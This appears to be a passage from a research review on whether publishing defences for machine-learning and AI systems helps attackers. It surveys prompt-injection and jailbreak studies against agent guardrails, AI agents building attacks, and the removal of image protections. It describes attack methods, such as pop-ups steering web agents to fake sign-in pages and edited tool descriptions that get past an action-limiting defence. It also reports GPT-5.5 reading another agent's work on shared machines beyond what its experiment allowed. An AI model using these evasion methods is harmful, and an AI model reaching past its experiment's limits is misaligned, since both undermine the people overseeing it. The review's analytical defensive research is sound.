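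The other repair addresses the cause of the leak by training the network to treat altered and unaltered photographs more alike, which should help its resistance carry over to new photographs. On Yale Face, the success of the defence-aware attack fell from 68.8% to 63.1%, while accuracy on new photographs under attack rose from 77.6% to 88.5%. Improving privacy and robustness together would have been hard without knowing why the leak occurred. On Fashion-MNIST, the leak almost disappeared, but accuracy on ordinary photographs dropped by about four percentage points.

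Luo and Li tested the obvious remedy for such leaks, differential privacy, which here means adding noise during training. When they combined it with adversarial training on CIFAR-10, accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 81% to 39%. They found that differential privacy did much of its damage on typical photographs, which had leaked little, while the serious leaks came from unusual photographs that the network had memorised.

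Measuring memorisation exactly would mean retraining the network without each photograph in turn. Luo and Li used the loss as a substitute, because photographs with a high loss tend to be the memorised ones. Their method adds a penalty to the usual training loss $L$:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\ell_i - \bar{\ell}\,\big)^2$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on photograph $i$ in a batch of $N$, $\bar{\ell}$ is the average, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows when a few photographs have much higher losses than the rest. It cut the share of CIFAR-10 training photographs that LiRA found from 20.3% to 12.4%, at a cost of about one percentage point of accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-100, a similar set with a hundred classes, it helped much less, reducing the share from 67.2% to 64.7%. So defenders did act on the explanation, as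 premise 7 predicts, but five years later they had only a partial repair.

### Reconstructing faces

Model inversion, the reconstruction of training data, seems to need another explanation, although many researchers blamed memorisation here too. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, tested this by training a face-recognition network on randomly shuffled names, so that it could only memorise. Attacks on it failed to reconstruct the faces. Attacks on a second network, trained on photographs with more than 97% of the pixels deleted, still produced faces that a separate classifier matched to the right person 59% of the time, compared with 63% for an undefended network of similar accuracy.

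Torp and colleagues argue that the features a network relies on matter more. An attacker can use the visible shapes that adversarial training favours to draw a recognisable face. Their defence therefore runs adversarial training in reverse:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big) + \lambda \min_{\delta} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y'\big)\Big]$$

The first term rewards the network for giving the right name $y$ to an ordinary photograph. The second rewards it for giving a wrong name $y'$ to a photograph that a small alteration $\delta$ has pushed towards that name. If an alteration makes a photograph of Anna look like Ben to the network, training teaches the network to answer "Ben", so it learns to use patterns that people can't see. Torp and colleagues trained ten networks, using this method on a randomly chosen half. The share of successful reconstructions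 fell from 84% to 6.5%.

The paper reports that the treated networks are easier to fool with adversarial examples, so an attacker who knows that a face-recognition system uses this defence knows how to evade it. This is close to the worry at the start of the section, but attackers may gain little in practice. Attacks with the usual budget of about 8/255 already reduced the accuracy of undefended networks to zero, so the extra fragility matters only for attacks that make much smaller changes to the input.

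It is less clear than this theory suggests that adversarial training makes reconstruction easier. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* used two classifiers to judge the same reconstructed faces. The standard classifier recognised the right person in 82% of the reconstructions from an undefended network and 43% of those from a strongly adversarially trained one. For an adversarially trained classifier, the figures were 46% and 90%. Neither classifier is a perfect substitute for a human observer, so it remains uncertain which network produced the more recognisable faces.

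The same study shows that pictures of a network's insides can be an unreliable guide to its weaknesses. It maps the gradients that attackers follow when they reconstruct a face. For a defence called NegLS, the maps clearly showed eyes, a nose and a mouth. This correctly suggested a weakness, since the standard attack succeeded only 10.5% of the time but a better attack raised this to 69.2%. For another defence, Trap-MID, the maps showed little of the face, yet success still rose from 40.1% to 87.3%.

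Attackers could have found most of these improvements by trial and error. The improvements came from making the search ten times faster and choosing between two loss functions, which the researchers did for every model. But the loss function that worked better against NegLS was adapted from NegLS itself, so this published defence did supply part of the attack that broke it. Nobody yet knows whether a practical defence can prevent reconstruction without making a model easier to fool.

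### Predicting side effects before anyone has found them

A general theory of side effects could be more useful to attackers than any single explanation, because it could direct them to weaknesses that nobody has looked for. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed how defences affect other risks and published a guideline based on the results. For each defence and each risk, they list the factors associated with it, such as the size of the model. If a defence and a risk move in the same direction when a shared factor changes, the guideline predicts that the defence makes the risk worse.

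Applying the guideline takes a good deal of judgement. Adversarial training and membership inference share six factors in their lists. Four of them wrongly predict that adversarial training reduces the leak of membership information. Only the size of the model and the difference between its behaviour on training data and on new data give the right prediction. Duddu and colleagues tell users to follow the most important factor when the factors conflict, and to check the prediction by experiment. An attacker who has to run the experiment anyway saves little time by using the guideline.

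Their survey also listed combinations that nobody had studied, which could look like a list of targets. One was the effect of adversarial training on attribute inference, where an attacker tries to work out a trait such as a person's race or sex from a model's behaviour. Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) tested this in *Amulet* and found no consistent effect. On census data, adversarial training raised the attacker's accuracy by only about two percentage points.

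The tests showed a clearer effect on model theft, in which an attacker trains a copy on the target's outputs. On a set of face photographs, agreement between the copy and the original rose from 88% to nearly 100% as the adversarial training became stronger. But the attacker got a less useful model, because the original had become less accurate and the copy reproduced its mistakes. The survey had already reported that robust models might be easier to steal, so the new tests helped defenders judge how much this matters.

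Duddu and colleagues also cover explanations that a live system gives with each answer, for example by marking the parts of an image that influenced it. Such explanations make it easier to create adversarial examples, copy the model and infer whether particular data was used to train it. They are riskier than a research paper because every query gives outsiders new information about a particular model, some of which they would otherwise need the model's parameters to compute. A company could reasonably publish how its defence works and still refuse to explain individual decisions to anonymous users.

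### Safety training in language models

People have used research that locates safety training inside language models both to remove that training from open-weight models and to strengthen it. Attackers don't need this research, since further training also removes the safeguards, but it may still save them work. Defenders can use it to improve later models, but not the copies already released.

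## Experiments that vary what the attacker is told

The most direct way to test premise 3 is to give similar attackers different amounts of information about the same defence and compare how often they succeed. Few researchers have done this, though two earlier results are similar. Learning that a model had a defence barely helped Fenaux and colleagues' strategic attacker, but information about how MELON works clearly helped Nasr and colleagues' automated search.

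Most of the newer experiments use language models as the attackers. Researchers can restart the same model with different instructions, whereas a person who has read a paper can't forget it before the next round. But a published defence may already be in the model's training data, so leaving the paper out of the instructions doesn't ensure that the attack is made without information from it.

### Three levels of knowledge about one guardrail

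*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that Uber uses for its customer-facing AI agents. It relies mainly on a list of tasks the agent is meant to do, such as booking a ride. A language model checks each request against the list before the agent sees it, then checks the agent's reply the same way. In tests with fixed messages, the best version blocked 97.0% of attacks and 93.5% of requests outside the agent's job. A list of forbidden requests, used alone, blocked only 14.5% of the requests outside the agent's job.

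The researchers then had six language models attack the guardrail with three levels of knowledge:

- its general architecture
- the exact model behind it and the structure of that model's prompt
- the exact wording of the list of allowed requests

Attackers could try again over several turns if their first attempt failed. The list helped them most. Once they knew there was a guardrail, knowing the exact model gave them no further advantage. Even against the most capable attacker with the list, the guardrail blocked over 85% of attacks, and it blocked at least 90% in all the other scenarios.

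These results suggest that the layers of disclosure differ a lot in how much they help attackers. It is harder to say how much the list helped. Fewer than 15% of attacks succeeded in the worst case, and at most 10% did otherwise. If the true rates were close to those limits, the list made attacks about 50% more likely to succeed. But Pal and colleagues don't give a separate rate for each level, so the gain could also have been as small as one percentage point or larger than ten.

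The attacker models also refused to write between 17% and 71% of the first-turn attacks because of their own safety training. Pal and colleagues call this a notable limitation but don't explain how they counted the refusals. Suppose an attacker refuses 50 of 100 tasks and the guardrail stops 40 of the other 50 attacks. Counting the refusals as blocked gives a rate of 90%, although the guardrail stopped only 80% of the attacks that reached it. A human attacker, or a model without safety training, would not refuse in this way.

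Uber's disclosure follows the same pattern as the results. The company published the method and named the model (Qwen3-30B-A3B), but withheld the production prompt, citing security risks and proprietary details. It also released the lists for four imaginary agents in its benchmark.

Pal and colleagues think attackers are fairly unlikely to obtain a real list. But the list would be as poor a secret key as a guardrail's blocked phrases, and anyone who uses a ride-booking assistant for ten minutes can guess most of its entries. The attackers' advantage in the experiment may therefore come from the list's exact wording or its less obvious entries.

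### When informed attackers also get feedback

A larger study mixes the effect of what attackers know with the effect of practice. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests defences for web agents, AI systems that click and type on websites for a user. In its attacks, an ordinary-looking pop-up leads the agent to a harmful destination that isn't visible on the screen. An attack succeeds if the agent then types into a fake sign-in page, grants a permission or requests a file.

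The uninformed attacker used fixed pop-ups. The informed attacker had a written description of what the defence examines and how it decides, but not its code or weights. This attacker could also test each page against the defended agent up to ten times and see how the defence responded. There were 180 pages for each of two kinds of agent, one that sees only screenshots and one that also gets a list of the buttons and fields on the page. The table shows attack success rates for some of the defences.

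| Defence | Page-reading agent, uninformed attacker | Page-reading agent, informed attacker | Screenshot agent, uninformed attacker | Screenshot agent, informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | | 92.0% | |
| SnapGuard: looks for signs of injection in the screenshot | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction: compares each action with the user's task | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
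| In-Context Defense: shows the agent examples of caution | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| WARD-2B: a trained detector | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| Embedding-I: an image classifier | 89.3% | 95.6% | 92.0% | 96.9% |

Averaged over all the defences in the study, the attack success rate rose from about 81% to 92% on the page-reading agent and from 78% to 92% on the screenshot agent. Most of the increase came from a few defences. The others barely hindered the uninformed attacker, so the success rate had little room to rise.

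The largest gains were against SnapGuard. Nearly all of its alarms on the fixed pages came from one check, which measures how complex the image is. Plain borders in the page-reading agent's screenshots were enough to trigger it. The informed attacker knew about the check and also received the measured values after each attempt. Disclosure probably weakens a defence that relies on one simple measurement more than one that combines many.

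It would be a mistake to credit the whole difference to knowledge. Let $r_{kf}$ be the success rate of an attacker, where $k$ is 1 if the attacker knows how the defence works and $f$ is 1 if the attacker gets feedback. Zhang and colleagues measured the difference on the left:

$$r_{11} - r_{00} = (r_{11} - r_{01}) + (r_{01} - r_{00})$$

The first bracket is how much a description of the defence raises the success rate of an attacker who gets feedback, and the second is how much feedback raises the success rate of an attacker who has no description. Separating them requires $r_{01}$, the success rate of an attacker with feedback but no description, and the study didn't include such an attacker.

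Some of the weakest defences give a rough idea of how much revision helps when the attacker has nothing to evade. Embedding-I and two similar detectors raised no alarms on the fixed pages, but ten rounds of revision still increased the success rate by about 6 percentage points on the page-reading agent and 4 on the screenshot agent, presumably by making the pop-ups more persuasive. The gain against SnapGuard on the page-reading agent was 65 points, so most of it must come from evading the detector. This doesn't show whether the attacker needed the description of SnapGuard or could have managed with the measured values alone.

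For some published defences the distinction matters less in practice, because anyone with the code can get unlimited feedback in private. Zhang and colleagues took pages that had worked on their original agent and tried them, unchanged, on agents built on two other models. On one of these, pages tuned against SnapGuard succeeded 91.3% of the time on the page-reading version and 95.2% on the screenshot version, the same rates as without SnapGuard. An attacker who knows which defence a company uses, and can get a copy, could therefore prepare the attack on another system. If only the paper is public and the defence runs on the company's servers, the attacker has to practise on the real system and risks being noticed.

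The defenders could also learn from the attacks. When Zhang and colleagues trained WARD-2B on the attack pages, the success rate of the fixed attacks fell to zero. But the retrained detector also raised alarms on 38.9% of harmless pop-ups shown to the screenshot agent and 76.7% of those shown to the page-reading agent, up from 1.1%, and few customers would accept that many false alarms.

### An informed attack that did worse

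Knowing how a defence works does not always help an attacker, even one who deliberately uses that knowledge. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence from the AI company Perplexity that limits what an agent may do during a task. Some limits come from the user's request, such as the only address the agent may email. Others come from records of similar tasks. If the agent uses far more tools or text than is normal for those tasks, the defence interrupts it and asks it to reconsider.

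Du and colleagues attacked RATION in four ways on a benchmark of simulated telecommunications tasks. The standard attacks came with the benchmark, and their designers did not know about RATION. The fixed informed attack was a single prompt, tailored to the defence and never revised. In the other two, a language model received a description of the defence and could revise each attack over as many as 200 runs.

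| Attack | Knowledge of RATION | Feedback from RATION | Success with no defence | Success against RATION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | No | 42.3% | 6.4% |
| Fixed, informed | Yes | No | 9.0% | 0.6% |
| Informed, revised by a method called PAIR | Yes | Yes | 64.5% | 12.0% |
| Informed, revised by a broader search | Yes | Yes | 42.2% | 15.7% |

The fixed informed attack, a single handwritten prompt, did about ten times worse than the standard attacks, which an automated system had refined for each task. Du and colleagues suggest that this may be because the standard attacks had already gone through many rounds of improvement against a surrogate agent. The informed attack was also much weaker when there was no defence, which supports this explanation.

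Dividing each attack's success rate by its rate without a defence allows for that weakness. RATION reduced the standard attack's success rate to 15% of its original level and the informed attack's to 7%, so there is still no sign that knowledge helped. The second figure is very uncertain, however, because so few informed attacks succeeded. The comparison shows that practice can help an attacker more than a description of the defence, but it can't show that the description is useless, because nobody gave it to the people or systems that had produced the standard attacks.

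The search allows a better comparison. Its attacks succeeded about as often as the standard ones against an undefended agent (42.2% and 42.3%), but about two and a half times as often against RATION. When Du and colleagues replayed the same attacks against seven other defences, the success rates ranged from 3 percentage points below those of the standard attacks to 6 points above, compared with 9 points above for RATION. At least part of the gain therefore came from fitting the attack to this defence. As in the study of web agents, the attacker had both a description and feedback, so their effects can't be separated.

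All the successful attacks from PAIR and the search altered the descriptions of what an agent's tools do. Du and colleagues had assumed an attacker couldn't change these descriptions. After they added a step that restores the originals, both methods, run again from the start, succeeded only 1.2% of the time. Testing with informed attackers thus revealed a false assumption in the defence and led to an easy repair, much as premises 6 and 7 imply.

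### Agents that receive the defence paper

Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of readers who can use a paper but couldn't have written it. An AI agent that could read a defence paper and break the defence without help could bring many more people into that zone.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can break 75 defences against adversarial examples for images. An agent can receive the paper describing the defence, the source code and 1,000 images to alter. It breaks the defence if it cuts accuracy to less than half the accuracy on the original images. Fifty-one of the defences are real research code. The other 24 come from a student course, whose designers had rewritten known defences to be as simple and readable as possible.

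Some published code is of little use to anyone, as the researchers found when collecting the real defences. They identified 211 sufficiently different defence papers with public code, spent a few hours trying to run the code from each, and succeeded with 46. The usual obstacles were outdated software libraries and missing instructions, which would hinder attackers and honest testers alike. The researchers stress that these failures don't mean the papers were wrong.

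The first results appeared in March 2025. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported higher scores in the version for that year's ICML, a machine-learning conference.

| Attacker | Version | Course defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | both | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | ICML 2025 | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents combined | ICML 2025 | 87% | 37% |

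The best single agent's score on real defences rose from 21% to 30% within months. Models have become much better at programming since then, so current agents would probably score higher. The attacks were already cheap, costing between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence in the March version, depending on the model.

In early trials, giving the agent the defence paper did not improve its chances of breaking the defence and sometimes reduced them. When a published attack had already broken a defence, giving the agent the attack paper did not significantly raise the success rate. Carlini and colleagues give no figures for either result.

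They explain that the agents got stuck before the papers could be useful. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in the required form, computed gradients for 22, carried out a simple one-step attack on 13 and broke 11. So 29 of its 40 failures came before it had any gradients to follow. It broke none of the 16 defences written for an old version of the software library TensorFlow, because it kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version.

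That doesn't explain the nine cases in which the defence ran but gave no usable gradients, a problem for which Athalye and colleagues had published a solution in 2018. A skilled human reader of their paper would have known what to try. Carlini and colleagues conclude that the models weren't yet sophisticated enough to make full use of such information. Alternatively, some of the attacks may have been in the agents' training data, in which case the paper in their instructions added nothing new. The researchers acknowledge this risk but doubt that it mattered much, since the agents did so badly.

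How a defence is written up may matter more than whether it is public. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the tidy course defences and 13% of the real ones, although both groups were public and implemented defences from the research literature. The two groups contain different defences, so some of the gap may reflect how hard the underlying ideas are to beat. But if readable code accounts for even half of the difference, it helps an automated attacker more than the paper did. This is a problem for anyone who wants to publish responsibly, because outside testers also need readable code more than anything else.

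### Agents that receive earlier attacks

*Claudini* (2026), a more recent experiment with stronger agents, found that the literature helped a great deal. AI agents designed new white-box attack algorithms for language models, starting from a library of 33 published attack methods with working code and scores for each. An agent proposed a new method, tested it and tried again based on the result, usually about a hundred times.

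To find out what the library contributed, the researchers repeated the process with agents that started from only one basic attack. They measured the results with a loss, which is how far the attacked model was from producing a given random text. A lower loss is better for the attacker, and zero would mean that the model was certain to produce the text.

| Agent | Best loss with one known attack | Best loss with the library |
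|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.12 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.03 | 1.06 |

The strongest method in the library scored 3.78 without further tuning. Opus 4.6 could beat that score without the library, but GPT-5.5 couldn't, and mostly adjusted the settings of the attack it already had.

The comparison probably understates the value of the literature, since the agents without the library could still use the internet, where Opus 4.6 found another published method by itself. It is evidently hard to keep information from a capable agent, even in an experiment designed to do so. GPT-5.5 noticed that a second agent was using the same computers, looked at that agent's solutions and began to build on them, so the researchers stopped the run and resumed it from an earlier point.

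The library was so useful because the agents mainly combined parts of existing methods and tuned the settings, and produced few new ideas. Their attacks still beat every published method. Against a safety filter with open weights, for instance, the best new attack succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 48% for the best existing one.

The attacks developed on random text also worked on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. They succeeded in all 50 test cases, while the best tuned version of an existing attack reached 82%. The agents had developed these methods on three unrelated models, without any information about SecAlign. This is a good example of premise 5, that attackers can get past a defence without studying it. Withholding the SecAlign paper would have made no difference to these attackers, but withholding the model's weights, which they needed to run the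 attack, would have stopped this form of it.

The researchers released all their attacks. They argue that the weaknesses exist regardless, that publication helps people build defences, and that silence "only helps the attackers who would find them anyway". They also see little potential for serious misuse, because the methods need access to the target's gradients. The first argument fits poorly with their own comparison, in which agents without earlier attacks did far worse, so some attackers apparently wouldn't find these methods on their own, or not for a long time. Their better argument is that defenders can use the same agents and library for testing. They propose that any new defence should at least survive such an attack.

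### Why the library helped and the papers didn't

Several differences between the two experiments could explain the opposite results, and they all point the same way.

The agents in *Claudini* started with a working target, a program that scored each attempt and code that ran, so they didn't have to repair anything first. In *AutoAdvExBench*, most failures came from the kind of engineering that this setup made unnecessary. The *Claudini* agents also had a library of programs with scores, which is much easier to build on than a paper, because a paper may leave out details and usually describes one idea. Carlini and colleagues note that the same is true for people, since Tramèr and colleagues had found a defence's code more useful than its description.

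The agents were also about a year apart. The inability to use an attack paper may have been a temporary weakness of models from 2024 and early 2025. If so, the finding that papers don't help is the one most likely to be out of date. Nobody has tested this by giving a current agent the real defences from *AutoAdvExBench* with and without the papers.

Finally, the measures differ. A small improvement in an attack shows up in a loss, but an agent that makes slightly more progress against a defence still counts as having failed if the defended model's accuracy stays above 50%. The defence paper might therefore have helped the agent without changing its pass-or-fail result.

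The library consisted of attacks, not defences, so *Claudini* is strong evidence that publishing attack methods helps later attackers, but only indirect evidence about publishing defences. That indirect evidence isn't negligible, because a builder who tests a defence and releases the attacks as clean, working code adds to the attacks that later attackers can use.

### Disclosed and undisclosed software flaws

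Another comparison comes from ordinary software. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, had AI agents attack and repair publicly disclosed flaws, as well as flaws with no public description or fix. The first group contained 209 flaws in how programs handle memory. The second came from five software environments and included some flaws that the researchers had reported privately but that were still unpatched.

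On the disclosed flaws, the three systems tested succeeded in 201, 167 and 161 of their 209 attacks, or between 77% and 96%. In the nonpublic environments, average attack scores ranged from 0.19 to 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. Heldt and colleagues warn against attributing the gap to disclosure, because it could equally come from the difficulty of the tasks, the choice of systems or the scoring. Attacks on the disclosed flaws were scored as pass or fail, while the nonpublic tasks gave partial credit. The agents attacking the disclosed flaws also received diagnostic information about the crash, and none of the three systems was among the seven compared on the nonpublic tasks.

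A small experiment within the nonpublic group did vary the information. An agent based on GPT-6 Sol worked on each environment with or without a hint about where in the source code to look. With the hint, attack scores rose in one of seven matched pairs, fell in two and stayed the same in four, for an average change of −0.095. Repair scores rose in one of nine pairs and stayed the same in the other eight, an average gain of 0.111. Each average depends on a handful of runs, and five of the attack pairs that the researchers inspected also differed in other settings, so the results are only weak evidence that disclosure helps defenders more than attackers.

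The study also includes an attacker who can read the defender's patch. In repeated contests, a defending agent changed the software, and an attacking agent then saw the change and responded. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code. In one round the researchers examined closely, a test confirmed that the patch stopped the original attack, but the attacker then read the patch and bypassed it.

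Those 115 wins include rounds in which the patch broke the program, so not all of them show an attacker exploiting a visible repair. The experiment also didn't include an attacker who couldn't see the patch. Elsewhere in the data, in 92 of 524 test intervals where the original attack no longer worked, at least one other attack still did. Many of the repairs were incomplete, and an attacker might have beaten them without seeing the new code.

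## What happens to defences in real use

In the experiments described so far, researchers either gave the attackers their information or played the attackers themselves. Premise 2 is about people outside the laboratory, who have to find a paper, understand it and have a target worth the effort. There is little direct evidence on how many meet these conditions, and most of it suggests that attackers usually have easier options.

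### Spam, phishing and blurred logos

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes four layers of defence that a spammer has to get past on Facebook. The first checks for automated behaviour, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for unusual activity, such as an account that acts too fast. Only the fourth examines the content, using the kind of classifier that research papers typically attack. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible. A paper that explained the classifier perfectly would help with only one of the four layers, and the first layer would still stop the rapid, repeated queries that many black-box attacks depend on.

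The researchers also searched for adversarial examples among real phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022 a security company's detector gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages. Two of the researchers went through half of them to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. The phishers had changed how the company's name looked in 25 of the 100, blurred the logo in 23, used cropping in 20 and left out the name in 16. Phishers have used tricks like these for decades to defeat software that reads text in images. Apruzzese and colleagues saw little resemblance to gradient-based attacks, but they admit that only the attacker knows for certain how a page was made.

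Cost may explain the preference for simple tricks. The head of AI at the security firm Sophos, whom they quote, said that the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that produces many varied attacks with no recognisable pattern, not calculating an adversarial example. If that is right, a paper that spares criminals the calculation doesn't save them much money.

In a 2021 contest, outsiders also beat detectors whose design they couldn't see. Contestants had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked, and saw only the probability of phishing that each detector assigned. Four teams succeeded with every page. The two winners had planned to imitate the detectors with a surrogate model, but switched to edits based on their knowledge of web pages because teams ranked higher if they sent fewer queries. They needed 320 queries and 42 days. A contestant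 working alone needed 608 queries but finished in 12 days. This supports premise 5, that attackers can get round an undisclosed defence, although the contestants were mostly security enthusiasts and probably more skilled than ordinary phishers.

### What reports of attacks leave out

These cases show that low-effort attacks work on deployed systems, but they are much weaker evidence that attacks informed by research are rare. The phishing study examined only pages that the detector was unsure about. If a page had fooled the detector completely, the detector would have confidently labelled it harmless and the analysts would never have seen it. An attacker who had read the research carefully would try to make pages like that.

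Public records have a similar gap. In August 2022 the AI Incident Database held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures, but a search for "evasion" returned two results and a search for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. A failure enters such a database only if somebody notices it, recognises what happened and is willing to disclose it.

As an invented example, suppose attackers carry out 1,000 attacks and use published research in 100 of them. If victims report 20% of the crude attacks and 2% of the research-based ones, the database receives 180 crude cases and 2 research-based ones. Research-based attacks then make up about 1% of the reports, although they were 10% of the attacks. The distortion can also go the other way, because a clever new attack is more newsworthy than a crude one such as blurring a logo. Case reports are therefore poor evidence of how often something happens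 in practice, even when they are good evidence that it can.

The cases are also old. *AutoAdvExBench* has since found that AI agents can break some research defences for a few dollars each, so an attack that follows gradients no longer requires an expert. Informed attacks may have become more common as a result, but this finding only shows what attackers can do, and confirming that they do it would take another search through real attacks. General-purpose tools have also improved, which reduces the need to study a defence at all, as in the dispute over image protection.

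### Glaze and Nightshade

Glaze, a free program from the University of Chicago, slightly alters an artist's pictures before the artist posts them online. People can train an image generator on a few of an artist's works to produce new pictures in the same style. The alterations are meant to make the generator learn a different style, but people can barely see them. Nightshade goes further and tries to corrupt the generator's training so that it links the artist's style with unrelated concepts. Both tools use adversarial perturbations to protect people, so the artist is the defender and the person copying the style is the attacker. People had downloaded the two programs 8.8 million times by 2025.

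Glaze's developers published their method and test results but kept the code private. The paper, *Glaze* (2023), reports that more than 93% of the artists surveyed thought the tool protected them effectively. On their website, the developers explain that they withheld the code "so as to raise the bar for adaptive attacks". They also warn artists that Glaze isn't a permanent solution, because a future algorithm may overcome it.

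The first known attack on Glaze, IMPRESS, appeared in late 2023. Its inventors shared their paper and code with the Glaze team, who ran the code and reported several limitations of the attack in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023). A stronger challenge followed in June 2024, when *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. The researchers trained a generator on protected pictures by each of ten artists, and asked people to compare its imitations with imitations based on unprotected pictures. If the protection had no effect, people would prefer the imitation based on protected pictures 50% of the time.

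The figure for Glaze was 30% before the researchers tried to remove the protection, whereas the developers' own evaluation implied at most 10%. Hönig and colleagues compared notes with the developers and traced the difference to small variations in how each team had trained the generator. Premise 6 predicts that builders will miss this kind of flaw, but the researchers needed details from the developers to find its cause. With the best removal method, which adds random noise and then redraws the picture with an ordinary upscaling model, the median was above 40% for all three tools.

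Keeping Glaze's code private didn't prevent its protection from being removed. The Glaze developers were unable to share the code, so Hönig and colleagues used the public Windows program without it. The published information may have helped a little. The *Glaze* paper had tested a similar removal method and claimed that Glaze resisted it, and the successful method changed one of that method's two steps. But upscaling was already a known way of cleaning images, so a forger could have thought of it without the paper.

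Hönig and colleagues also weakened the artists' protection with DiffPure, the purifier that other researchers had designed to protect classifiers. A published defence can therefore help attackers directly when it removes perturbations that someone else's protection relies on. In this case, withholding DiffPure would not have kept Glaze secure, because the upscaling method worked better.

Hönig and colleagues informed the developers before publishing. They argued that artists were at a permanent disadvantage, because nobody can improve the protection on a picture that a forger has already downloaded. They also worried that a weak tool could leave artists worse off, because those who trusted it might post work they would otherwise have kept offline.

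In reply, the Glaze team thanked Hönig and colleagues for "responsibly disclosing" the attack and confirmed that it had a significant effect on the first version. The team pointed out that removing the protection also destroys detail, especially in faces and textured art. It mainly objected to the idea that imperfect protection is worse than none, arguing that spam filters and antivirus programs are useful despite being imperfect and that artists know they will have to update their tools. The team also attributed to the paper the view that nobody should release protection that might later fail, but Hönig and colleagues made the weaker claim that artists should not rely on such tools and asked for other kinds of protection.

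Both sides have a point, and they are partly answering different questions. The Glaze team used the attack to build version 2.1, which resists it better, so disclosure led to a repair, as expected from premise 7. The repair helps protect pictures that artists haven't posted yet but not older copies, so an artist is in much the same position as a developer who has released a model's weights. Whether Glaze is still worth using depends on how many forgers bother to remove it, which the study didn't measure. The study also relied on paid online participants, because most of the artists the researchers approached were reluctant to join a study that would expose the tools' limits.

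### Attacks that needed only examples, or nothing

A year later, LightShed used publicly available protected images to learn what Glaze's and Nightshade's alterations look like, then detected and removed them without needing either tool's code. Its developers reported 99.98% accuracy in detecting images protected by Nightshade. Keeping a defence's algorithm secret gives little protection against this approach if the protected images share a recognisable pattern, because artists have to publish those images. LightShed's developers decided to share their code only on request and for research, so by 2025 both sides were withholding code from the public.

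Defenders have tried to improve their methods by studying why LightShed works. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) attributes LightShed's success to the protective alterations being more regular than the images they are added to, and explores less uniform alterations as a possible remedy.

The next attack required no knowledge of how the protection worked. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave protected images to ordinary image generators with a short, plain instruction to clean them. This removed the protection in eight case studies of watermarks, deepfake protection and style protection, including Mist. It did better than attacks designed for a particular kind of protection in the four case studies that compared them. Larger and newer generators removed protection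 more effectively.

The researchers then tried to use full knowledge of their own attack to design alterations that would survive it, but failed with both kinds of protection they tested. They told the creators of the affected tools what they had found and released their code. For this class of defence, whether the design is published now seems to matter little to attackers. Publishing the attack hasn't yet led to a repair, but it at least lets artists know not to depend on protection that anyone with an image generator can remove.

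### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Unlike the artists, Anthropic can replace its protection everywhere at once, and it has done so publicly with a guardrail for its Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers*, published by its researchers in early 2025, describes one classifier that checks what users send and another that checks the model's answers, mainly for help with chemical and other weapons. Developers write a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, called a constitution, and language models turn it into training examples. Anthropic published the method but not the trained classifiers, much as Uber described its guardrail but withheld the production prompt.

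The company also paid outsiders to attack the system. The main aim was to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets the model to answer a whole set of forbidden questions.

| Version | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Invited testers: 183 people, over 3,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| Revised version | Public demonstration, February 2025: 339 people, about 3,700 hours | Four people passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak |
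| Second generation, published in January 2026 | Over 1,700 hours of testing | No universal jailbreak |

The prototype's clean record is less impressive because it refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing power. The revised version was practical. In automated tests, it reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It refused 0.38 percentage points more of ordinary users' requests and needed 23.7% more computing power. Within a week of opening it to the public, Anthropic learned that a universal jailbreak could still defeat it.

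The second generation judges each answer together with the conversation that led to it, because judging answers alone had left a weakness. It refuses about 0.05% of real traffic and is much cheaper to run. This illustrates premises 6 and 7 better than most academic defences do, since outsiders found a failure and the company had the means and a commercial reason to improve the system.

The demonstration is weaker evidence about premise 3. Participants could read the paper, but the test didn't compare those who had with those who hadn't. Bounties also attract people who are willing to report what they find. Someone who wanted to use a jailbreak for a weapon, or to sell it, would have a reason to stay away, so there may be more jailbreaks than were reported.

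### What people do with an attack that worked on them

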